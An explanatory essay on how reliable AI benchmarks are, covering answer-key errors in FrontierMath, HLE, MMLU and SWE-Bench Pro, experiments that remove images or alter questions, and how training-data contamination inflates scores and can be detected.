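Epoch AI expected few errors in FrontierMath. It commissioned second reviews of a random subsample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, according to its description of the benchmark. Its later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported that the estimated error rate at release was 7% and that Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

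In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors, and that Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

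The 42% figure includes every problem with an error that Epoch addressed, so it isn't directly comparable with the third of problems that had fatal errors, but both figures are several times the original estimate. Rechecking a problem that takes a specialist days is expensive, and a second reviewer who follows the author's solution may repeat the author's mistake. By 2026 models could produce independent solutions to many of the problems, which probably made the errors much easier to find.

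The low estimate affected how Epoch interpreted its own results. Epoch had earlier estimated that existing models could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even counting every problem that any of them might solve with repeated attempts. To be cautious, it attributed 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of reach. The later review flagged fatal errors in more than 30% of the problems. Models may have "solved" some of these, so the overlap between faulty and unsolved problems is unknown, but the 20% can't be taken as a measure of mathematics that models could not do.

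Single errors also matter when a test is this small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults found in January 2026, one in the automatic grader and one in a problem statement. Fixing the grader gave GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 credit for a problem they had already solved, and one problem is worth two percentage points in a private set of 48. The other fault was a misprint in a public problem, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed.

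### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

A filter like HLE's, which keeps the questions that frontier models fail, raises the share of wrong keys even when contributors are careful.

Take 1,000 submitted questions, of which 5% have a wrong key, and suppose the screening models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The 50 questions with wrong keys all survive, because a model that solves them gives an answer that doesn't match. Of the 950 sound questions, the models solve 760, which the filter throws out, and 190 remain. Wrong keys are now 50 of 240 questions, about 21%. In general, with a share e of wrong keys at the start and a share s of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

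e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the screening models solve 80% of the sound ones, wrong keys make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%, of the questions that survive. This share rises as the screening models improve. It reaches 34% if they solve 90% of the sound questions, and more than half if they solve 95%. A team that built a new exam this way with today's models would need a far cleaner set of submissions than HLE's makers did, or much more thorough checking afterwards.

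HLE's numbers fit this account. Under 19% of attempts passed its filter. If every question with a wrong key passed, wrong keys in 3.3% of attempts would be enough to produce wrong keys in 18% of the questions that passed, and 5.4% would produce 29%. The calculation is rough, because contributors could submit several versions of one question and reviewers later discarded about half of the candidates, but it shows that the audits are compatible with contributors being right about 95% of the time. FutureHouse also blames the incentive to defeat the models, which it thinks led to "gotcha" questions that confused their own writers.

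As models improve on an ordinary exam, faulty questions make up a growing share of the ones they still miss. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on several medical benchmarks and found 107 questions on which all twelve disagreed with the answer key. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. One question was whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages everyday activities, is adequate by itself for judging outcomes after a stroke. All twelve models answered no, but the answer in the key is yes.

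A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the keys and judged those for 65 of the 107 questions (61%) wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. Some of these verdicts may be mistaken, since a model made them, but the difference is large. A "hard medical exam" built from the 107 would consist mostly of disputed questions.

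### Searching for faults with models and statistics

Checking by hand is slow, so auditors have looked for signs that a question or its answer key may be wrong. MMLU, the older test on which leading models score near the maximum, is convenient for testing these signs because human annotators have already checked part of it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* re-annotated 5,700 of its questions across all 57 subjects, a set known as MMLU-Redux, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

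On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a study that used agreement between models to flag possible errors in answer keys. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already settled 34 of these. Yue and Vance settled 29 more and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, experts chose a third option for one, and the other had no fully correct option.

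One of the 69 asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when Americans import a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key is that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with a key is a precise signal of error, but it misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, so a search based on unanimity would have missed 60%. Together the two efforts found at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions. That is far below the rates for HLE, as expected for an exam that was not filtered against frontier models, although MMLU's questions are also easier to write correctly.

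A team at Stanford looks for faulty benchmark questions using statistics on the responses of many models. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes the faults as ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". The reasoning behind such methods is that models with high total scores should get a sound question right more often than models with low ones. When stronger models fail a question and weaker ones succeed, either the question measures something different from the rest of the test or its key is wrong, and a person should check it. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), a news account from the university, reports that about 5% of the thousands of items the team evaluated could have serious flaws.

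This kind of method can't detect a wrong key when every model fails the question, because there is no pattern across models to examine. Wrong keys are concentrated among those questions. The method can also flag a sound question in a narrow specialism that a generally weaker model happens to know well.

Coding benchmarks can have faulty answer keys too. SWE-Bench Pro asks models to add features to real software and uses automatic tests as the answer key. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five software engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation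 of it. Some tests required particular names or structures that the instructions never mentioned, so working code failed, and others checked too little, so incomplete code passed. An independent audit of the whole set, described by its author in comments collected as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24%.

### The noise ceiling

Errors in a key limit what even a perfect model can score. Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of sound questions it answers correctly, and let e be the share of questions with a wrong key. On the sound questions, which make up 1 − e of the exam, the model earns a(1 − e). On the others a correct answer earns nothing, and the model gets the point only if its answer happens to match the wrong key. Call the chance of that g. The expected score is then

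S = a(1 − e) + ge.

With a = 0.95, e = 0.18 and g = 0, the score is 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78%, so a model that knows nearly everything on the exam would appear to fail more than a fifth of it. Setting a = 1 gives the noise ceiling, 1 − e(1 − g), which is the highest score to expect from a fully competent model. With g = 0, the ceiling is 82% using the makers' figure of 18% for e. Using FutureHouse's figure of 29%, it is 71%, but only for the chemistry and biology questions.

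HLE-Verified gives a rough estimate of g, the chance of matching a wrong key. Before revision, the models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions that later needed correction. Some of those questions were garbled but had correct answers in the key, so g is probably lower than these scores. At g = 0.15 and e = 0.18, accidental matches add less than three percentage points.

Rearranged, the formula estimates true accuracy as a = (S − ge)/(1 − e). Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the first version of FrontierMath's lower tiers. If a third of those problems had fatal errors (e = 1/3) and the model never matched a wrong answer (g = 0), it solved about 57% of the sound ones. This assumes that the sound and faulty problems were equally hard, which nobody has checked.

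Wrong keys distort rankings less than scores. If g is the same for two models, the errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − e and don't change their order. In the HLE-Verified results, the seven models rank in the same order before and after correction, except that correction breaks a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. But Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points on the original questions to 3.5 on the corrected set, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had matched more of the faulty keys. Errors in the key therefore matter more when deciding which of two close models is better than when identifying which models are near the top.

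If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were impossible to pass, no model could exceed 70%, yet the best pass rate that OpenAI reports is 80.3%. Part of the gap exists because some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and a model can pass those tasks with incomplete code. Adding them to the 65.9% of tasks that the engineers did not call broken gives 75.3%, still five points below the best reported score. Either the engineers were too strict, or models passed tests that depended on unstated details. The independent auditor says that models can pass such tasks by guessing what the maintainers wanted or by having memorised their code. That auditor's lowest estimate is that 15% of tasks are unsolvable, which would put the ceiling at 85%, above the best reported score.

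A score above the ceiling can mean that the auditors overestimated the errors, or that the model earned points it should not have. To tell these apart, a tester can check how often the model agrees with keys that are certainly wrong. Frequent agreement is a warning sign, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers and the model is unlikely to match the key's by chance. The model may have seen the key in training, found it online, or repeated the question writer's mistake from the same source. FutureHouse gives the example of a question about how long a pharmacist may keep an opened single-dose ampule in a sterile environment. The answer in HLE's key is one hour. By FutureHouse's reading of the US standard, that limit applies to vials, and the contents of an ampule must be used immediately. A slide from a California pharmacy board meeting can give the wrong impression, and AI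 research tools that find it often reproduce HLE's answer.

0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a short blog item and a weak source, reports an independent audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. It attributes a plateau of 92–93% on GPQA Diamond to faulty questions, but the top score has since reached about 96%. Unless models are giving the same wrong answers as the key, no more than about 4% of the marks on Diamond can be out of reach.

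### Whether AI auditors favour AI answers

Most of these audits used AI models at some stage, and developers of the models under test ran two of them. A corrected key could therefore shift towards the answers that models give, both when auditors choose which questions to check and when they decide on the new answers.

The choice of questions is the more obvious problem. If auditors examine only the questions where models disagree with the key, they will find the errors that lowered models' scores and miss those that raised them, so every correction raises the score. The MMLU study's signal works this way by design, and it missed 51 known errors. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, agents named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, while engineers did so in 9.4%. Weak tests are the fault that inflates scores. The difference is consistent with the concern that audits miss errors in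 models' favor, but it could have other causes, since the engineers found more faults in general.

There is less evidence on the new answers. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models can produce the word that fits a definition, and had Llama-3.1-70B rebuild the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English items. The new list was identical for 61% of the items and longer for another 28%. Under the rebuilt key, 9% to 28% of the models' most frequent answers to items they had originally failed became acceptable, and the share was highest for Llama models. A model family's habits of phrasing can affect a list of synonyms more than a numerical answer in physics, so the effect on HLE or FrontierMath is likely to be smaller.

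Models used as auditors can also agree too readily with the existing answer key. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) asked models to check a grammar test made of paired sentences, where one sentence in each pair is meant to be acceptable. The models agreed with the intended label so often that they looked more accurate than a panel of five human judges. But they caught only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

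Using several models helps less than one might hope. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong, judged by the existing keys, on 13% to 22% of the questions in three standard tests and on 79% in the hardest one. In the MMLU study, by contrast, models that unanimously disagreed with the key were almost always right. That study used twelve recent models from three companies on much easier questions, and agreement probably becomes weaker evidence as questions approach the limit of what models know. Models from different developers can also make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, in a fact-checking experiment, the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family resembled those of a large Qwen model more closely than a smaller Qwen model's errors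 did.

Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8.2 points from the corrections in HLE-Verified, near the bottom of the range, which suggests that they did not favour it. A general bias towards models' answers would be harder to detect. After correction, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the revised questions and, judging by the table, only about 24% on the rest. The difficulty filter would produce such a gap, because models could always have solved many of the revised questions, which stayed in the exam only because the key was wrong, but a key that had moved towards the models' answers would produce the same gap.

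Zhai and colleagues used agreement between models as a reason to recheck a question and let experts decide, but models also suggested some of the corrections. To separate the two explanations, specialists would have to answer a random sample of the revised questions without seeing either answer key or any model's answer. The sample should also include questions that models got right, because errors in the models' favour would be among those.

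## Experiments that remove the image or alter the question

A sound answer key does not show how a model reached its answers. To find out, researchers alter one feature of a question, keep everything else the same and compare the scores. If they remove the X-ray from a question about it and a model does just as well, the question does not require the X-ray. Shuffling the answer options should make no difference, so if the score falls, the model was relying partly on their order.

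Both inferences can go wrong. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, describe a question that asks for the resting-potential points on a numbered graph of a nerve signal. Nobody can answer it without the graph, but a model that reads charts badly will fail with or without it, and the unchanged score would wrongly suggest that the graph is unnecessary. Another of their examples asks for the colour of a sidewalk in a photograph. "Gray" is a good guess without the photograph, so a correct answer does not show whether the model used it. An altered question can also be harder for incidental reasons, such as clumsier wording.

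### Scores without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on case questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, after removing the images. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA. Many of the questions can evidently be answered from the written case histories, especially those from JAMA, which clinicians rated as mostly solvable from the text.

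For a stricter test, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed needed the image. Each has five options, so guessing scores 20%, and the text may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. The standard error of the lower score is about 3.7 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the 17.7 points above the guessing rate. If a model either answers correctly without guessing or guesses evenly among the five options, a score of S means that it answers (S − 0.2)/0.8 of the questions without guessing. For GPT-5, that is 58% with the image and 22% without it.

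The image raised GPT-5's score on these questions by a net 28.6 points. This is not the share of questions on which GPT-5 used the image, because an image can also turn right answers into wrong ones. From the two scores alone, the share that GPT-5 got right only with the image could be anywhere from 28.6% to 62.3%. GPT-5 may also have used the image on questions it could have answered without it.

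The difference between scores with and without images also depends on what a model does when the image is missing. GPT-4o scored 46.3% with images and 3.4% without them, because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. This difference of 42.9 points is much larger than GPT-5's, although GPT-5 scored higher with images.

To find out where GPT-5's extra marks came from, Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to 20.0%, the guessing rate, so it had been getting information from the original set of options. That set may have been in its training data, or the way the writers built the wrong options around the right one may have revealed the answer. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, so much of the difficulty had been in telling similar diagnoses apart.

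In a separate test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that supported a different answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which suggests that it often failed to follow the new evidence. However, they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses without them keeps half its accuracy without using any shortcut. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and got 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) right without them, which is 63% of its accuracy with images. Asadi and colleagues describe these questions as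 having four options, so guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its accuracy above that level. With MMMU-Pro's usual ten options, the figure would be about 56%.

Newer tests vary widely in how much they depend on the image. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images, and removed or revised those they found answerable from the text alone. Across 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, average accuracy was about 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. Some models received slightly different text in the two conditions, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, 16.8 points, for six models that received identical text.

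The image matters far more in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also ran the model three times without the images and videos to separate luck from shortcuts. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. In one lucky pass, it correctly answered that the director was too far away for a musician to touch without standing up.

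The images also account for much of the difference between models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy on 960 questions ranged from 57% to 94% with the image, but only from 49% to 60% without it. GPT-6-Luna, for example, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. Han and colleagues likewise found that the gap between their best and worst models narrowed from 38.6 points to 18.5. This supports using such benchmarks to rank models on how well they read images, even when models can earn part of their score without the image.

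A question can also require its image without using it as scientific evidence. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting life-science images, compared its questions with the biology, medicine and chemistry image questions in HLE. Some of the HLE questions used the picture mainly to identify something, such as an organism photographed in a national park, and then tested knowledge about it. A model would do badly on such a question without the picture, but a correct answer is little evidence that the model can judge what conclusions an experimental image supports.

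### MMMU-Pro's three changes

MMMU-Pro changed MMMU in three steps, which can be read as three experiments. The first step removed questions that text-only models could answer. One such question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure, and the options list the stages in different orders. Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image but that the standard sequence was probably option A, which was correct.

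| Model | MMMU validation set | After filtering, about 4 options | About 10 options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Random guessing | 22.1% | 24.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |

Filtering lowered these models' scores by four or five points. Adding options lowered GPT-4o's score by another 10.7 points, from 64.7% to 54.0%, partly because guesses were less likely to be right. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, its 64.7% means that it knew 53% of the answers, and it should have scored about 59% with ten options. On that assumption, roughly half the fall came from fewer lucky guesses. The other half suggests that GPT-4o had been ruling out weak options,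 or that some of the new wrong options were unusually tempting.

Putting the question inside the image tests a different skill without changing the subject matter, so the fall in VILA-1.5-40B's score almost to the guessing rate is not evidence about its knowledge of university subjects. Yue and colleagues found that most models could transcribe the text accurately and that asking them to do so first hardly changed their scores. They attribute the difficulty to handling text and picture together. This test is useful for someone who sends screenshots to a model, but the first two changes are more informative for judging research ability.

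MMMU-Pro's filter, which used four text-only models from 2024, became less effective as models improved. GPT-5.1 could answer almost half of the remaining questions without images. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, a filter that removes every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the rest.

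But B-Clean removes too many questions. If every question needed its image and three models guessed independently among four options, at least one model would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and the filter would remove them all. It also keeps questions that models reliably get wrong and questions whose answer key is wrong. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are only for comparing the models that took part.

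MMMU-Pro's own filter, which gave each model ten attempts per question, was less affected by lucky guesses. A model guessing independently among four options would pass it on only about 2% of questions. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions with images, was also cautious and removed only the 497 questions that all five of its commercial models answered without the image. Removing them lowered average accuracy with images by 3.9 points and did not change the ranking of models. B-Clean, by contrast, changed the ranking on two of three benchmarks. The effect of shortcuts on a leaderboard therefore depends heavily on how strictly the auditor defines them.

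### Training a text-only model on the test

Testing a model without the images shows which questions it can already answer blind, but not which it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for such patterns before a benchmark is released. They split its questions into five parts, train a small text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored using a model that was not trained on it. Comparing the result with the same model's score before training separates patterns in the test from what the model already knew.

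Training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and rooms in videos, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench, another test of vision. The patterns are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks whether books or another object are closer to the camera, the answer is the books in 60 of 64 cases.

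These patterns can make progress in language look like progress in vision. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. They then filtered out 54% of the benchmark's questions, targeting those with predictable answers. The gap between the trained model's scores with and without video widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which suggests that it didn't widen just because the test was smaller.

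On MMMU, by contrast, training on the test changed the text-only model's score by less than one point, even though GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o's success without images must therefore come mostly from its original training, but the method cannot distinguish knowledge of the subject from memory of the questions.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters, very small by current standards, on a public set of about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. Using only patterns learned from text, it beat every frontier model they compared it with on held-out questions, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. *SurgCheck* (2026) found a similar reliance on learned patterns in a model trained on questions about images of surgery. Without the image, the model's accuracy on questions about the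 surgeon's action fell only from 79.4% to 72.6%. On a less biased set of questions, it scored 29.7% even with the image.

Questions with several images have their own shortcut, which is to answer from just one of them. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, audited 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks and found that one image or the text alone was enough for 24.2%. They checked the audit by turning all the images but one grey and calculating

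ρ = (score with one image − score with none) / (score with all images − score with none).

A value near 1 means the other images add almost nothing. The median across 23 models was 0.78 on questions the audit rejected and 0.18 on those it kept. These figures come from the models' behaviour rather than the auditors' opinions, so they are good evidence that the audit found a real difference between the two sets of questions.

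### Is background knowledge a shortcut?

Experts also use what they already know. A doctor who reads of a productive cough and a fever will think of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, and is usually right to. *VMMU* argues that models use prior knowledge in a similar way when they answer its questions without the image. Its five commercial models averaged 72.7% with the image and 51.5% without, against a guessing rate of 25.9%. *VMMU* also sorted Gemini 3 Pro's answers without the image by the reasoning the model gave, and 78% relied on subject knowledge or on ruling out options. The model's output described 253 of the questions as remembered, but reviewers could match only 56 to the original exams, and removing those 56 changed average accuracy by 0.06 points.

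That is a reasonable argument against calling the scores worthless. It is less conclusive about the cause, because a model may not have found its answer through the reasoning it writes down, and it can reproduce a memorised answer without saying so. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image often described one in detail, in language that looked no different from their descriptions of real images.

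Whether a model shows expertise by answering correctly without the image depends on what it knows. Knowing the usual order of a virus's life cycle will help in a laboratory, but knowing that a test's counting questions usually have the answer "2" will not. Brown and colleagues' method helps to separate these two kinds of knowledge, and its results suggest that MMMU mostly rewards the useful kind. But subject knowledge is not the same as visual ability, so a high MMMU score is better evidence that a model knows university material than that it can interpret an unfamiliar image.

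For research, the difference is clearest when the evidence contradicts expectations, and researchers are often looking for such evidence. In *VMMU*, 42% of the errors that models made with the image repeated the answer they had given without it. If the answers given without the image had been spread evenly among three wrong options, the figure would have been a third at most. Han and colleagues classified the errors on their laboratory questions and found that, for the median model, about a fifth came from putting familiar science ahead of what the image showed. Expectations are right about most textbook examples, so an exam built from them will rarely reveal this fault.

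An expert would also notice that the X-ray was missing. In Han and colleagues' test, only 9.2% of replies to questions without their images said that the evidence was missing and declined to answer. The prompt had asked for an answer, so the figure is not a fair measure of how often models would notice in normal use. Asadi and colleagues avoided that problem by asking 200 questions about nonexistent images with no further instructions, and the models still confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Exam scoring gives no credit for declining to answer when an image is missing. GPT-4o's refusals on the NEJM questions were the right response, but they put its score below the guessing rate.

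### Changing the options and the wording

Shuffling answer options now has little effect on strong models. In *VMMU* it changed average accuracy by a third of a percentage point. On the 175 NEJM questions, shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points without the image and raised it by 4.6 points with the image, but these changes amount to ten and eight questions and could easily be chance.

Removing the correct option has a much larger effect. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" on MMLU and a set of Spanish university entrance questions, and accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), the same kind of change lowered accuracy from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Some of this drop is due to unfamiliarity with the format rather than ignorance. After a short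 course of extra training, accuracy on the altered questions rose to 57.7%, and the training is unlikely to have taught the models that much science.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from ruling out options on GPQA. They combined the options from five questions on the same topic into one list of 20 and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This makes elimination harder, because each question now has 19 alternatives to rule out instead of three, but it should not lower the score of a model that recognises the right answer, provided no other option in the list also fits. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 88.7% to 81.2%, and the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 65.5% to 50.8%.

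The length of the list does not itself cause the losses. On a reading test, Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list the same length, and every model did at least as well as on the ordinary multiple-choice version. But all the models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand, so the losses could be smaller in normal use. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 1.2 points, less than the variation between two versions of the lists. Elimination therefore explains a modest part of the strongest models' multiple-choice scores. These models have more trouble noticing that no answer fits. When the team deleted the correct answers to some GPQA questions from the lists and allowed "none" as a reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an option for 38% of those questions.

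Experiments that change the wording give less uniform results. *Position* (2025) had a model reword GPQA questions, which had a small but noticeable effect on GPT-4.1. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. But GPT-4o is an older model, and it is reasonable for a model to need clear spelling, so changes that preserve both meaning and clarity are better evidence. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which object is in front of which. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them completely, for instance by turning "in front of" into "behind", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

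Average scores can hide such effects, but comparing answers question by question can reveal them. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes names or number formats in GSM8K problems, such as "$5" to "5 dollars", and counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original but fails the altered version. In the puzzle experiment, adding irrelevant statements left GPT-5 mini's average almost unchanged, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some answers would have changed on a second run of the identical question, so testers also need to run the original question repeatedly for comparison. These changes can all affect a researcher who asks a model a question only once, in whatever words come to mind.

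## Training-data contamination and answer leakage

To tell whether a model knows the subject of a question or has seen the question before, an investigator has to work out how the question or its answer could have reached the model. Removing an image or rewording the question cannot fully distinguish these two cases.

The most familiar route to contamination is pretraining on text from across the web. Benchmark questions appear on dataset sites, in papers and in blog posts, sometimes with the answers. Benchmarks built from older material carry more risk, so MMMU is at greater risk than HLE or FrontierMath, whose questions were new. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused earlier benchmarks or human exams. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked six multiple-choice tests and found contamination ranging from 1%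 to 47%. Contamination was associated with clearly higher scores on ARC and HellaSwag but had little effect on MMLU.

A developer can also train a model on close imitations of a test's questions without copying any of them, as Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench's templates. This is harder to judge than copying because the practice may also improve the model's other work, as with Cronbach and Meehl's coached pupils.

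The third route is privileged access. A developer that pays for a benchmark may receive the questions, and perhaps the solutions, before anyone else. Finally, a model with a search tool may find the answer online during the test, even if its training data is uncontaminated.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Let a be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it would get right without any leak. Let c be the share of questions that leaked, and r the chance that a leak rescues a question the model would otherwise fail. The model would fail a share 1 − a of the questions, and leaks turn a fraction cr of those failures into correct answers. The observed score is therefore

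S = a + cr(1 − a).

With c = 0.2 and r = 0.8, a model with a true score of 60% scores 66.4%, and one with a true score of 95% scores 95.8%. The weaker model gains 6.4 points and the stronger one 0.8, because the stronger one has fewer wrong answers for leakage to correct. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 29.4, so equal leakage makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

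Weak and strong here are relative to the exam. A frontier model with a true accuracy of 40% on HLE would score 49.6% under the same leakage, so leakage inflates scores more on a hard new exam than on one that models have nearly mastered. For an observed score of 96%, about the current best on GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a true accuracy of (0.96 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 95.2%. Only very heavy leakage would make the true accuracy much lower. If 90% of the questions had leaked and the model answered correctly 90% of the leaked questions it would otherwise have missed, a score of 96% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 79%.

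The formula assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the rest and that a leak never makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. It also assumes that c and r are the same for every model compared, which is doubtful. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so r may be higher for them, and c will be lower for models whose developers filter the training data carefully.

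### Detecting leaked questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for short overlapping strings from each question and flag any question with a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool for very large text collections, uses strings of ten tokens. Developers can run this check on their own training data, but outsiders rarely have access to that data. The 2023 contamination report instead used a search engine and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the searches cost about $900.

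Text-overlap checks produce false alarms when a question quotes a well-known passage, because every copy of the passage matches. They also miss rewordings, translations and anything in a developer's private data. *SoftMatcha 2* also searches for near matches, which catches some rewordings but also produces more false alarms. Its team had to read the extra matches and sort them into real contamination, shared templates and errors.

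Canary strings are long random sequences that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. A model that can has almost certainly trained on a page containing the string, because nobody could guess it, but that page might have discussed the benchmark without including any questions. Canary strings also fail when copies circulate without them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in the Scale AI study *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found copies of HLE and GPQA on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face from which other users had removed the string.

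A third method is to give a model the opening words of a question and ask for the rest. If the continuation matches the original closely, the question was probably in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and found pronounced signs of contamination in both. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean counterpart to MMMU, gave three frontier models the image and the first 35% of each longer question, with and without the name and year of the exam. It found no strong evidence of memorisation. However, the models usually did not attempt a faithful continuation, and a model that does not reproduce a question may still have memorised the answer.

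Another version hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to restore it, since its exact wording does not follow from the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They could not have memorised the new questions but still succeeded on some, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern. Testers therefore need new questions to measure the false-alarm rate.

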